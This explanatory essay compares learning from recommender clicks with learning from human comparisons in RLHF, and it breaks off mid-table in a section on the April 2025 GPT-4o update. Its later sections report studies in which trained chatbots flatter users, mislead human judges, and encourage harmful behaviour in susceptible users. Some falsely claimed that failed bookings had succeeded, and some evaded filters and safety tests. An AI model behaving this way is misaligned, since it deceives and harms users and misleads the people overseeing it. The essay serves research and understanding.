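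Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, but they replaced both of these parts. They fitted neural networks using the Bradley-Terry formula. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They thought it would be better to ask the questions whose answers would be most useful, an idea for which they cited Akrour and colleagues, but they left this to future work.

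Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward modelling to learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains models to put things such as search results in order. They noted that researchers had applied it to both explicit feedback and click-through data. For clicks, they cited Joachims's 2002 paper and the 2005 study that tracked students' eyes. They thus acknowledged learning from clicks as a precursor of the reward model, although the click research they cited was on search engines, not recommenders.

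It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI started from that work. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, and the 2017 paper had credited Bradley and Terry. The team may have noticed the resemblance to learning to rank only after the method worked.

### The reasons they gave

Christiano and colleagues wanted a better way to tell a system what to do. A designer can write a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, but it is hard to write one for a task like scrambling an egg, and a formula that only roughly captures the goal can reward the wrong thing. A person can demonstrate the task instead, but this doesn't work for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person can also score everything the system does, but training may require thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive.

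Comparisons avoid these difficulties because people can recognise a good backflip even if they can't perform or define one. The judges don't have to be experts. In most of the 2017 experiments, they were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They watched two clips of one to two seconds each, then picked the better one, rated them equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

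With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward function. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model supplied the rest of the scores.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested what a system learns from each kind of answer, using a simulated judge that never made mistakes. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues similarly found that people judging text struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for a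 number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made a broader case, which assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. For example, a person can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves lead to a win, which they would need to know to teach a system by demonstration. Leike and colleagues hoped that people could therefore train systems to do things people couldn't do themselves.

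In these arguments, researchers considered learning from the behaviour of a person performing the task. Clicks would have been hard to use anyway. A simulated robot has no users, and OpenAI's experimental summaries in 2020 had no audience comparable to the millions of viewers whose responses to recommendations YouTube could log.

### Clicks and comparisons side by side

| | Click in a recommender | Deliberate comparison |
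|---|---|---|
| Did the person see both items? | Not necessarily, and BPR doesn't check | Yes |
| Who judges? | The user, for herself | Usually a hired labeller, for the researchers |
| By what instructions? | None | From a sentence or two to detailed guidelines |
| When does the person choose? | Often before watching, from a thumbnail | After seeing both outputs |
| What does it cost? | Almost nothing | Seconds to minutes of paid time |
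| Can the system influence the judge? | Yes, possibly over years of use | Mainly through the outputs under comparison |

Because a labeller sees both outputs, researchers don't have to guess whether the person saw the option they didn't choose. Having to guess this is the biggest weakness of Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). Researchers can also show two summaries of the same post together in random order, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they evaluated finished models. Shuffling a recommender's feed to learn more about a user would make the feed worse for that user.

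Instructions let researchers specify what they want people to judge. In one of the 2017 tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright. The robot learned more from the contractors' comparisons than from those of a simulated judge that used the real reward function. An app that learns from its users' behaviour can't give them such instructions, such as asking them to ignore how tired they are.

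Giving labellers instructions changes whose preferences the system learns. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, and hired labellers because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. They gave the labellers detailed guidelines, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked how often the labellers agreed with them. Labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Clicks are a flawed signal, but they come from the people who receive the recommendations.

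Comparisons cost far more to collect than records of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. Comparing summaries takes longer because people have to read them. Stiennon and colleagues collected almost 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labellers' time, probably at least two minutes each on average. Narayanan's hypothetical TikTok user leaves about eight times as many reactions in four years without being paid.

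A labeller is also harder to change than a user. When Stiennon and colleagues trained their language model, each summary was a separate task with a single reward at the end. Nothing that happened later affected that reward, so the model had no direct incentive to alter how labellers would judge its next summary. The equivalent in Russell's argument about recommenders would be a myopic system, which maximises only its immediate reward.

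This protection is incomplete because a myopic learner can still pick up long-term strategies if developers repeatedly keep the versions that score best. Labellers may also reward an output that only looks good. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks in how people labelled.

### Learning from reactions in conversation

Some researchers did try to train chatbots on implicit feedback. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a chatbot to learn from how people replied to it. Their 2019 paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, argued that collecting preferences with buttons doesn't scale, and cited the 2017 paper as an example of that method.

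The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges. From these they calculated several rewards, such as how positive the person's replies were, how long the conversation lasted, how many words the person typed and how often they typed "ha". They also rewarded chatbots for asking questions, since this can show that someone is listening. People could also vote individual replies up or down, which gave the researchers an explicit signal to compare with the other rewards.

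They then trained a separate chatbot on each reward and had paid workers rate it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The table gives some of the totals.

| What the chatbot learned from | Total rating (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the person's replies | 15.4 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 |
| Words the person typed | 13.7 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.6 |
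| Upvotes and downvotes | 13.0 |
| The person's laughter | 13.0 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn preferences. However, the margins of error were around 1.5 points, so sentiment's lead over votes is uncertain. People also rarely voted, even though the researchers had asked them to, so the experiment compared plentiful implicit feedback with sparse explicit feedback. It did not test comparisons by labellers hired to make them.

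The chatbots also found ways to exploit the rewards. Without any restraint, one learned to ask a question every turn and to make every sentence as long as the software allowed, although much of the result was nonsense. Jaques and colleagues prevented this by penalising a chatbot for moving away from the language model it had started as. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues later used, the reward for an output becomes

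reward − β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes some reply 100 times as likely as it was, that reply loses β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. A reply that the original model would hardly ever have written therefore has to earn a much higher reward to be worthwhile.

With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more realistic sentences and became polite and cheerful, presumably because people had responded well to cheerfulness. They got more positive reactions than the original language model, but no better ratings for quality. The version that got the strongest reactions in its best conversations also wasn't the one people rated highest. Jaques and colleagues accepted that their rewards were an imperfect proxy for human judgments of quality. Engagement had caused the same problem in recommenders, but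 here it appeared in a small experiment with no company trying to hold anyone's attention.

Both OpenAI teams credit Jaques and colleagues for the penalty, so a standard part of RLHF came from a project on implicit feedback. Ziegler and colleagues also cite the project among experiments that use human evaluations as rewards, without objecting to its source of data.

### Was it a reaction against engagement?

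Safety researchers criticised behavioural data. In 2016 Christiano proposed that news feeds rank posts by people's considered judgments, and in 2018 Evans and colleagues wrote that clicks mostly record quick impressions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues, describes a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type makes them more popular still, so an advertisement with one brief burst of clicks can stay on top permanently. This example is an objection to feedback loops, which could distort other kinds of data too.

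The researchers who developed learning from comparisons usually had faulty proxies other than people's behaviour in mind. Leike and colleagues say that optimising automatic scores for translations and generated images produces bad results. They mention choosing music for a user as a task with relatively few ways to cause damage. Stiennon and colleagues mainly wanted to replace ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote.

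The closest thing to a documented motive appears near the end of the 2020 paper, where Stiennon and colleagues write that many applications optimise measures that are "only rough proxies for what the designer intends", and give clickbait in YouTube's recommendations as an example. They hoped that learning from preferences directly could make such applications better for people. The example was already dated, since YouTube had stopped ranking by views in 2012. The passage comes in a discussion of the technique's possible effects on society, not in the explanation of why the team used comparisons.

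Other safety researchers wanted to learn from more kinds of behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treated comparisons, demonstrations and even pushing a robot away as choices that reveal what a person wants, often unintentionally. In principle, a click is another such choice. Milli later audited Twitter's feed, so a researcher could be interested in implicit feedback and still have strong doubts about engagement.

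The idea that researchers chose comparisons in 2017 because they distrusted engagement data is therefore a later interpretation and isn't documented. Christiano's proposal for news feeds makes it plausible that such doubts influenced him, but doesn't show that they did.

The explicit philosophical case against revealed preferences came later. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished revealed preferences from intentions, interests and values as possible goals for an AI system. *Position* (2024), a review of alignment research that draws on his work, lists three objections: people want some things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should behave, and they adapt what they want to their circumstances, so their preferences may not show what they really want or deserve. By 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* described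 an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, and used clicks as its example.

Gabriel wrote that AI can't become ethical just by learning from the choices people already make, because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. His argument applies to a labeller choosing between two summaries as much as to Ruth choosing another tool clip.

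## Do deliberate judgments avoid the faults of clicks?

Unlike Ruth, a labeller who compares two summaries has seen both options and has instructions. But a labeller paid to judge summaries all day has reasons to hurry, and a model trained on their choices learns whatever those choices reward.

### Labellers who may have checked for copying

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained language models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 judgments for each task from labellers at Scale AI. Labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news, rates that looked suspiciously high.

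The models had mostly learned to copy. They copied whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Simply copying the first three sentences of the text beat the trained models in 55% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

Copying makes a summary more likely to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate. Models that had first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries were accurate. The errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences wrongly. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying, so to some extent the models did what they had asked for.

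Labellers in a study by Ziegler and colleagues preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They inferred this from the results rather than observing it. If they were right, those labellers were relying on a cue that often goes with quality, much as people rely on a thumbnail when deciding what to click.

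The researchers also had trouble catching poor work in time. They retrained the reward model as new judgments came in, so by the time they identified a careless labeller, the model might already have learned from that person's answers.

### Two sets of agreement figures

When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their labellers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely. Those labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

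The agreement rates of 46% and 77% are not directly comparable, because it is harder to agree on the best of four summaries than the better of two. Random guessing would give 25% agreement in the 2019 study and 50% in the 2020 study. A near-tie for best can also lower agreement more when judges choose from four. Suppose one judge ranks four summaries A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. They disagree on which is best but agree on five of the six possible pairs, or 83%.

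A rough correction for chance is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Labellers with researchers | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 46%, corrected to 0.28 | 60%, corrected to 0.47 |
| 2020, better of two | 77%, corrected to 0.54 | 73%, corrected to 0.46 |

After this correction, the researchers agreed with one another about equally in both studies, while the labellers' agreement with them nearly doubled. The studies are still not fully comparable, because Stiennon and colleagues excluded pairs on which someone had no preference, and their 77% comes from summaries written by a single model. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the pair, and they estimated an average of 73% for the whole training set.

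Part of the improvement probably came from making shortcuts harder. Labellers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. New labellers did paid practice and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers dismissed the worst performers.

More deliberation also increased agreement. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. However, the team usually paid for only one judgment per pair to cover more pairs.

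Agreement between labellers and researchers is also a limited test of quality. If the same irrelevant feature impresses both groups, they will agree, and the model will still learn the wrong thing.

### How training exaggerates a bias

Length is one such feature. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. Overall it did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people chose the improved version (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. People may have chosen the shorter versions less often because they had a slight bias towards longer text or because those edits were less obvious improvements, but the drop was more than twice as large for the reward model.

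The language model trained on those scores wrote longer summaries. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after the researchers adjusted for length. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from length, although the study limited summaries to 48 tokens (roughly words), which left little room for padding.

Labellers can also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They had a language model label each answer for features such as being truthful, authoritative or in line with the user's stated beliefs, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being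 chosen by more than about six percentage points, but training can turn a small, consistent preference into regular behaviour. The problem persisted in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

Training can go wrong even if the labels have no consistent bias, because a reward model trained on a limited number of them will misjudge some outputs. A language model trained to get high scores will tend to produce the outputs that the reward model overrates. To measure this effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of their summariser against one reward model, varying the strength of the penalty that kept each version close to the original language model. They then asked labellers to compare the versions' summaries with human-written ones.

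The summaries improved with light training, but after more training labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. This effect is called over-optimisation.

The automatic score ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on those summaries. When the researchers picked summaries by their ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model. A model of deliberate judgments was therefore a better proxy for quality than a formula, though still an imperfect one.

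Collecting more labels improves the reward model slowly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, gaining another four points or so would take around a million comparisons.

The errors are harder to correct when labellers can't tell that an answer is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, then compared their judgments with known right answers. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. People with more time might have caught more errors,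 but paid labellers often work under similar time limits.

### Predicting survey answers

Recommender companies also collect deliberate judgments by asking users about what they have just watched, but they can't ask about every video. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

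Many platforms predict the missing answers and use the predictions in the ranking. Jonathan Stray said in a podcast interview (Hendrix 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that this sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting a click.

Meta added a small model of this kind to its existing recommender for Reels, Facebook's short videos. The app asks randomly chosen users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5 (*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). The small model uses the main model's predictions about clicks, likes and so on, along with other information, to estimate the chance of a good rating.

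If Ruth's app did this, it might learn that people like her give low ratings to the videos they watch to the end late at night. The survey answers would in effect determine how much each predicted behaviour counted, which company staff otherwise choose by hand.

The predictions are better than the rules they replace but far from reliable. According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's old rule picked as matching a user's interests did match them. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks are still wrong. At a 2024 workshop for researchers and staff from seven platforms, one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). At that level, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation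 in people's answers.

Kuaishou uses survey answers differently. Its software also learns to predict them, but only to help train the ranking model, and the predictions play no direct part in choosing videos for users. Li and colleagues train the system on behaviour and survey answers together, by minimising

behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The behaviour loss is the BPR loss. The survey loss has the same pairwise form, but its pairs come from questionnaires, and it trains the model to rank a video that satisfied the user above one that didn't. The model learns from the survey answers through a separate set of parameters, because the far more numerous clicks would otherwise outweigh those answers.

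The alignment loss then transfers what the model learned from the surveys to the main ranking. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique for training language models on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues say that work on aligning language models inspired them, so in this case a recommender company borrowed from chatbot training.

### The wording of the question

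Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Users also tend to give a four or five on any five-point scale. To counter this, YouTube used a scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

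Companies can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The company could then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision to demote certain posts.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared three questions. They asked users in 18 countries whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The team then used a model to predict who would come back the next day. With behaviour and background information alone, its predictions were correct 78.0% of the time. Adding the answers about returning raised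 this to 83.0%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

That is a useful result for a company that wants people to return. But a person who keeps opening an app she regrets using could truthfully say she is likely to return. Ruth might say so about the tool clips, which she gave two stars. Her answer would be deliberate, but it would be about her future behaviour, so it could share the faults of behavioural data.

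### Quality, short-term use and retention

The companies' own experiments mostly report that using survey answers to train or adjust the ranking improves everything at once.

| Question behind the ranking | Users' reactions | Use | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: satisfied with this video? (7 days, two settings) | "Satisfied" answers up 0.9% and 0.5%; "dissatisfied" down 0.7% and 1.1% | Watch time up 0.6% and 0.5% | Up 0.04% in both |
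| Meta: does it match your interests? (over 10 million users) | High ratings up 5.4%; low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% | "Improved", with no figure |
| Bakhshi and colleagues: likely to return for more? (14 days) | "Not interested" presses down 2.6%; reported content down 1.4% | Likes up 0.17%; skips down 0.19% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

The gains in retention are tiny. The 0.03% gain has a margin of error of 0.026, so the true effect could be close to zero. A test of one or two weeks also cannot show whether people will still be glad of the change in a year.

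Companies may also find no trade-off because of which changes they choose to launch and publicise. Facebook's managers had been unwilling to accept fixes that substantially reduced engagement, and a company that rejects such fixes will mostly have successes to report. Meta gives videos with high predicted ratings only "a modest boost", so these tests don't show what would happen if predicted satisfaction replaced engagement as the main objective.

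A feed trained on survey answers should get better survey answers, so independent checks of its quality would help. Facebook had some evidence of this kind from a 15-day test in 2020. It ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to a document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Longer experiments have tested another kind of signal, quality scores that don't depend on the user. Facebook removed several such scores, including ones that demoted clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, before the rise that YouTube reported.

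Most companies decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two, so a test of either change could have led them to the wrong decision. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. These results make it plausible that ranking by survey answers also helps in the long run, but a quality score is a different signal from a survey answer. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. The newer company tests provide some evidence, over days or weeks.

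### Telling the feed what you want

Controls let users tell a recommender system what to do instead of rating posts, but few people use them unless they are prominent. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. A small X on every post works better than a settings page. After Facebook began using clicks on the X to predict which posts people would dislike, users were 3.3% more positive about whether posts were worth their time, and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8 to 10%.

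Language models can let people describe the feed they want. Participants in the 2024 workshop thought this might help, because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed list of options. But they doubted that users who wouldn't press a button would write whole sentences.

People may also need help to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants designed their own feeds, either by filling in a structured specification or by answering interview questions. They rated posts from the interview-based feeds higher than those in their baseline feed (by 0.25 in the study's statistical model), but the feeds they had specified by hand were not reliably better (0.06). The interview's advantage appeared only when the researchers adjusted for how each person had rated the baseline posts, and a simpler test found no difference. Participants also rated the posts just after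 designing the feeds, when they might have been inclined to approve of what they had asked for.

*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a platform's test of a conversational system on real users. The full system reduced negative feedback and raised a measure of people taking up new interests by 0.16%. A version with only the buttons that suggest feedback got 3.3% more clicks on the interface but did not significantly improve the feed, so judging the buttons by clicks alone would have made them look like a success.

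A written request also leaves part of the ranking to the app. If Ruth asks for fewer tool clips and more history, the app still has to choose among thousands of history videos, and it may choose the ones that keep her watching longest. Her request also records what she thought she wanted on the day she wrote it. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment designed to run longer, with volunteers' feedback changing their Facebook feeds over several months.

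### Which faults remain

Deliberate judgments remove some of the faults of clicks, but it depends on who is judging and how.

| Fault of clicks | Hired labeller comparing two outputs | Survey in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| The person may never have seen the alternative | Removed | Remains, because users rate only videos the app showed them |
| Position in the list affects the choice | Removed on average, if the order is random | Reduced, because users rate the video after seeing it |
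| It is unclear what the act means | Reduced by instructions | Reduced, but depends on the wording |
| People act on impulse | Reduced, unless labellers rush | Reduced, unless users rush |
| Heavy users count for more | Replaced by the views of a few labellers | Reduced by random sampling, though few people answer |
| Appealing features stand in for quality | Shared | Shared |
| Training exploits the model's errors | Shared | Shared |

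People also favour what they agree with in both settings. Labellers tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences mostly removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. More time to think would not necessarily change either result, because people may sincerely prefer to read things they agree with.

Deliberate judgments are also scarcer than clicks, so developers have to predict most of them. Shah's objection applies to summaries as well as feeds, because a model can give high scores to terrible things that its training data didn't cover. Kuaishou's engineers checked their questionnaire by confirming that satisfied users also watched and interacted more than usual. That is a sensible test of whether the answers are random, but it can't validate the answers that matter most, such as Ruth's two-star ratings of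 clips she watched to the end.

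## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' reactions?

Hired labellers judge only a small sample of what a chatbot writes. Users react to far more of it, and a company can record their reactions about as cheaply as a video app records clicks. Some companies now train on these reactions, which makes their chatbots more like recommender systems.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for its opinion of a poem she wrote, and it praises the poem. She presses the thumbs-up, asks a follow-up question, and opens the chatbot again the next day. The company could train the chatbot on any of these reactions, but they mean different things.

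| Reaction | Closest equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A rating | She judges one answer, in passing and without instructions |
| Asking for a new answer | Skipping a video | She rejects the first answer before she has seen the second |
| Accepting a suggested piece of text or code | A click | She may accept it without checking it |
| Continuing the conversation | Watch time | She may continue because the first answer was no use |
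| Coming back the next day | Retention | Nobody can trace her return to one answer |
| Choosing between two answers shown side by side | A deliberate comparison | She has no guidelines |

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but it doesn't compare one response with another. Ruth hasn't seen the frank criticism the chatbot could have given her, and she may be rewarding the advice or just the compliment.

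Training on accepted suggestions again raises the problem of how to interpret a lack of response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation of a reinforcement learning software project, describes an experiment with a programming assistant called Continue. If a programmer doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds, the software records a rejection, even though she might still be reading it. The suggestion was at least on her screen, whereas an unclicked video in BPR's training data may never have been shown to the user.

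### Chatbots that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make the chatbots more engaging. The researchers thought hired labellers would be expensive and would find it hard to judge which replies were engaging.

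They trained small reward models on earlier conversations. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one (a "retry"), and a third whether both would happen. When a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot didn't change, because the reward model only chose among its replies.

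Irvine and colleagues gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

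The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. Predicting retries hardly lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as predicting whether people would continue the conversation. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide to retention, although both measure engagement.

Star ratings were less useful. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than pursuing the best ones. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

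The paper is a rough draft, with an "X" in place of some of its numbers, but the groups were large enough to make the main results fairly credible. The results are less informative about whether users benefited, because Irvine and colleagues assume that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, and all their measures depend on that assumption. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night counts as a success whether it comforts him or keeps him from calling a friend.

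### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Chai as one reason to study what happens when chatbots learn from users. Micah Carroll, who co-led the work, had earlier simulated recommenders that shift people's preferences. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues argued that a system is more likely to have an incentive to influence people if it can do so easily. A recommender has to choose among videos other people made, but a chatbot can write something new for each user.

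Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers as those users would. They then trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs-up data, which rarely comes in pairs.

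There were four kinds of task, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence | Support for what they were tempted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
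| Advising someone who is thinking of trying something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
| Answering political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

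Users in the booking task rewarded a false answer because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. They would presumably have punished the answer if they had known. This can happen even when users aren't gullible, because they can rate an answer only on what they know at the time.

It seems unlikely that everyone would reward encouragement to drink or gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first task but made only a small share of the users susceptible. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, like the notes a memory feature might keep. Susceptible users' profiles implied that they were easily persuaded or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied that the users were independent.

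When just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 98 of 100 people press thumbs-up only for good advice, and the other two press it only for encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, one that encourages everyone gets 2, and one that tells the two groups apart and responds accordingly gets all 100. Targeting adds only two thumbs-ups, but it loses none, so training doesn't discourage it. The result held even when the profiles didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

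A recommender also treats each user differently, whereas a model trained on labellers' choices usually has no information about the person judging it. Williams and colleagues point out that such a model can exploit only weaknesses that labellers share on average. Training a chatbot on its users removes this protection, which makes the chatbot more like a recommender.

Williams and colleagues mostly trained the chatbot to look only one or two replies ahead. They also tried up to ten, but the training became unstable and didn't make the chatbot much more harmful. Their results therefore don't depend on the long-horizon strategies in Russell's argument about recommenders. The chatbot could exploit how some users already reacted, without having to change what they wanted.

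The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic, especially that of users who try something harmful and then rate the chatbot more highly. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad advice, but it does show that a safety-trained model can learn to give such advice if even a few people reward it and the model can recognise them.

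### Which safeguards worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the chatbot scored better on standard tests, so this safeguard could have made a harmful model look safe.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a different language model, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the several versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise, and it would be harder for a user too.

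Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored about the same as before training. These tests didn't include the cues that triggered the behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest checking conversations from the training data itself, which only the company training the model can do.

The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It often proposed deceiving users for their own good. A reviewer who read this reasoning might have noticed the deception, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

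### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that it had trained partly with a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this reward was one of several changes in the update, along with better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. To see how this could happen, suppose the chatbot can give Ruth either honest criticism of her poem or flattery. (These numbers are invented.)

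| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted reward from thumbs | 0.3 | 0.9 |
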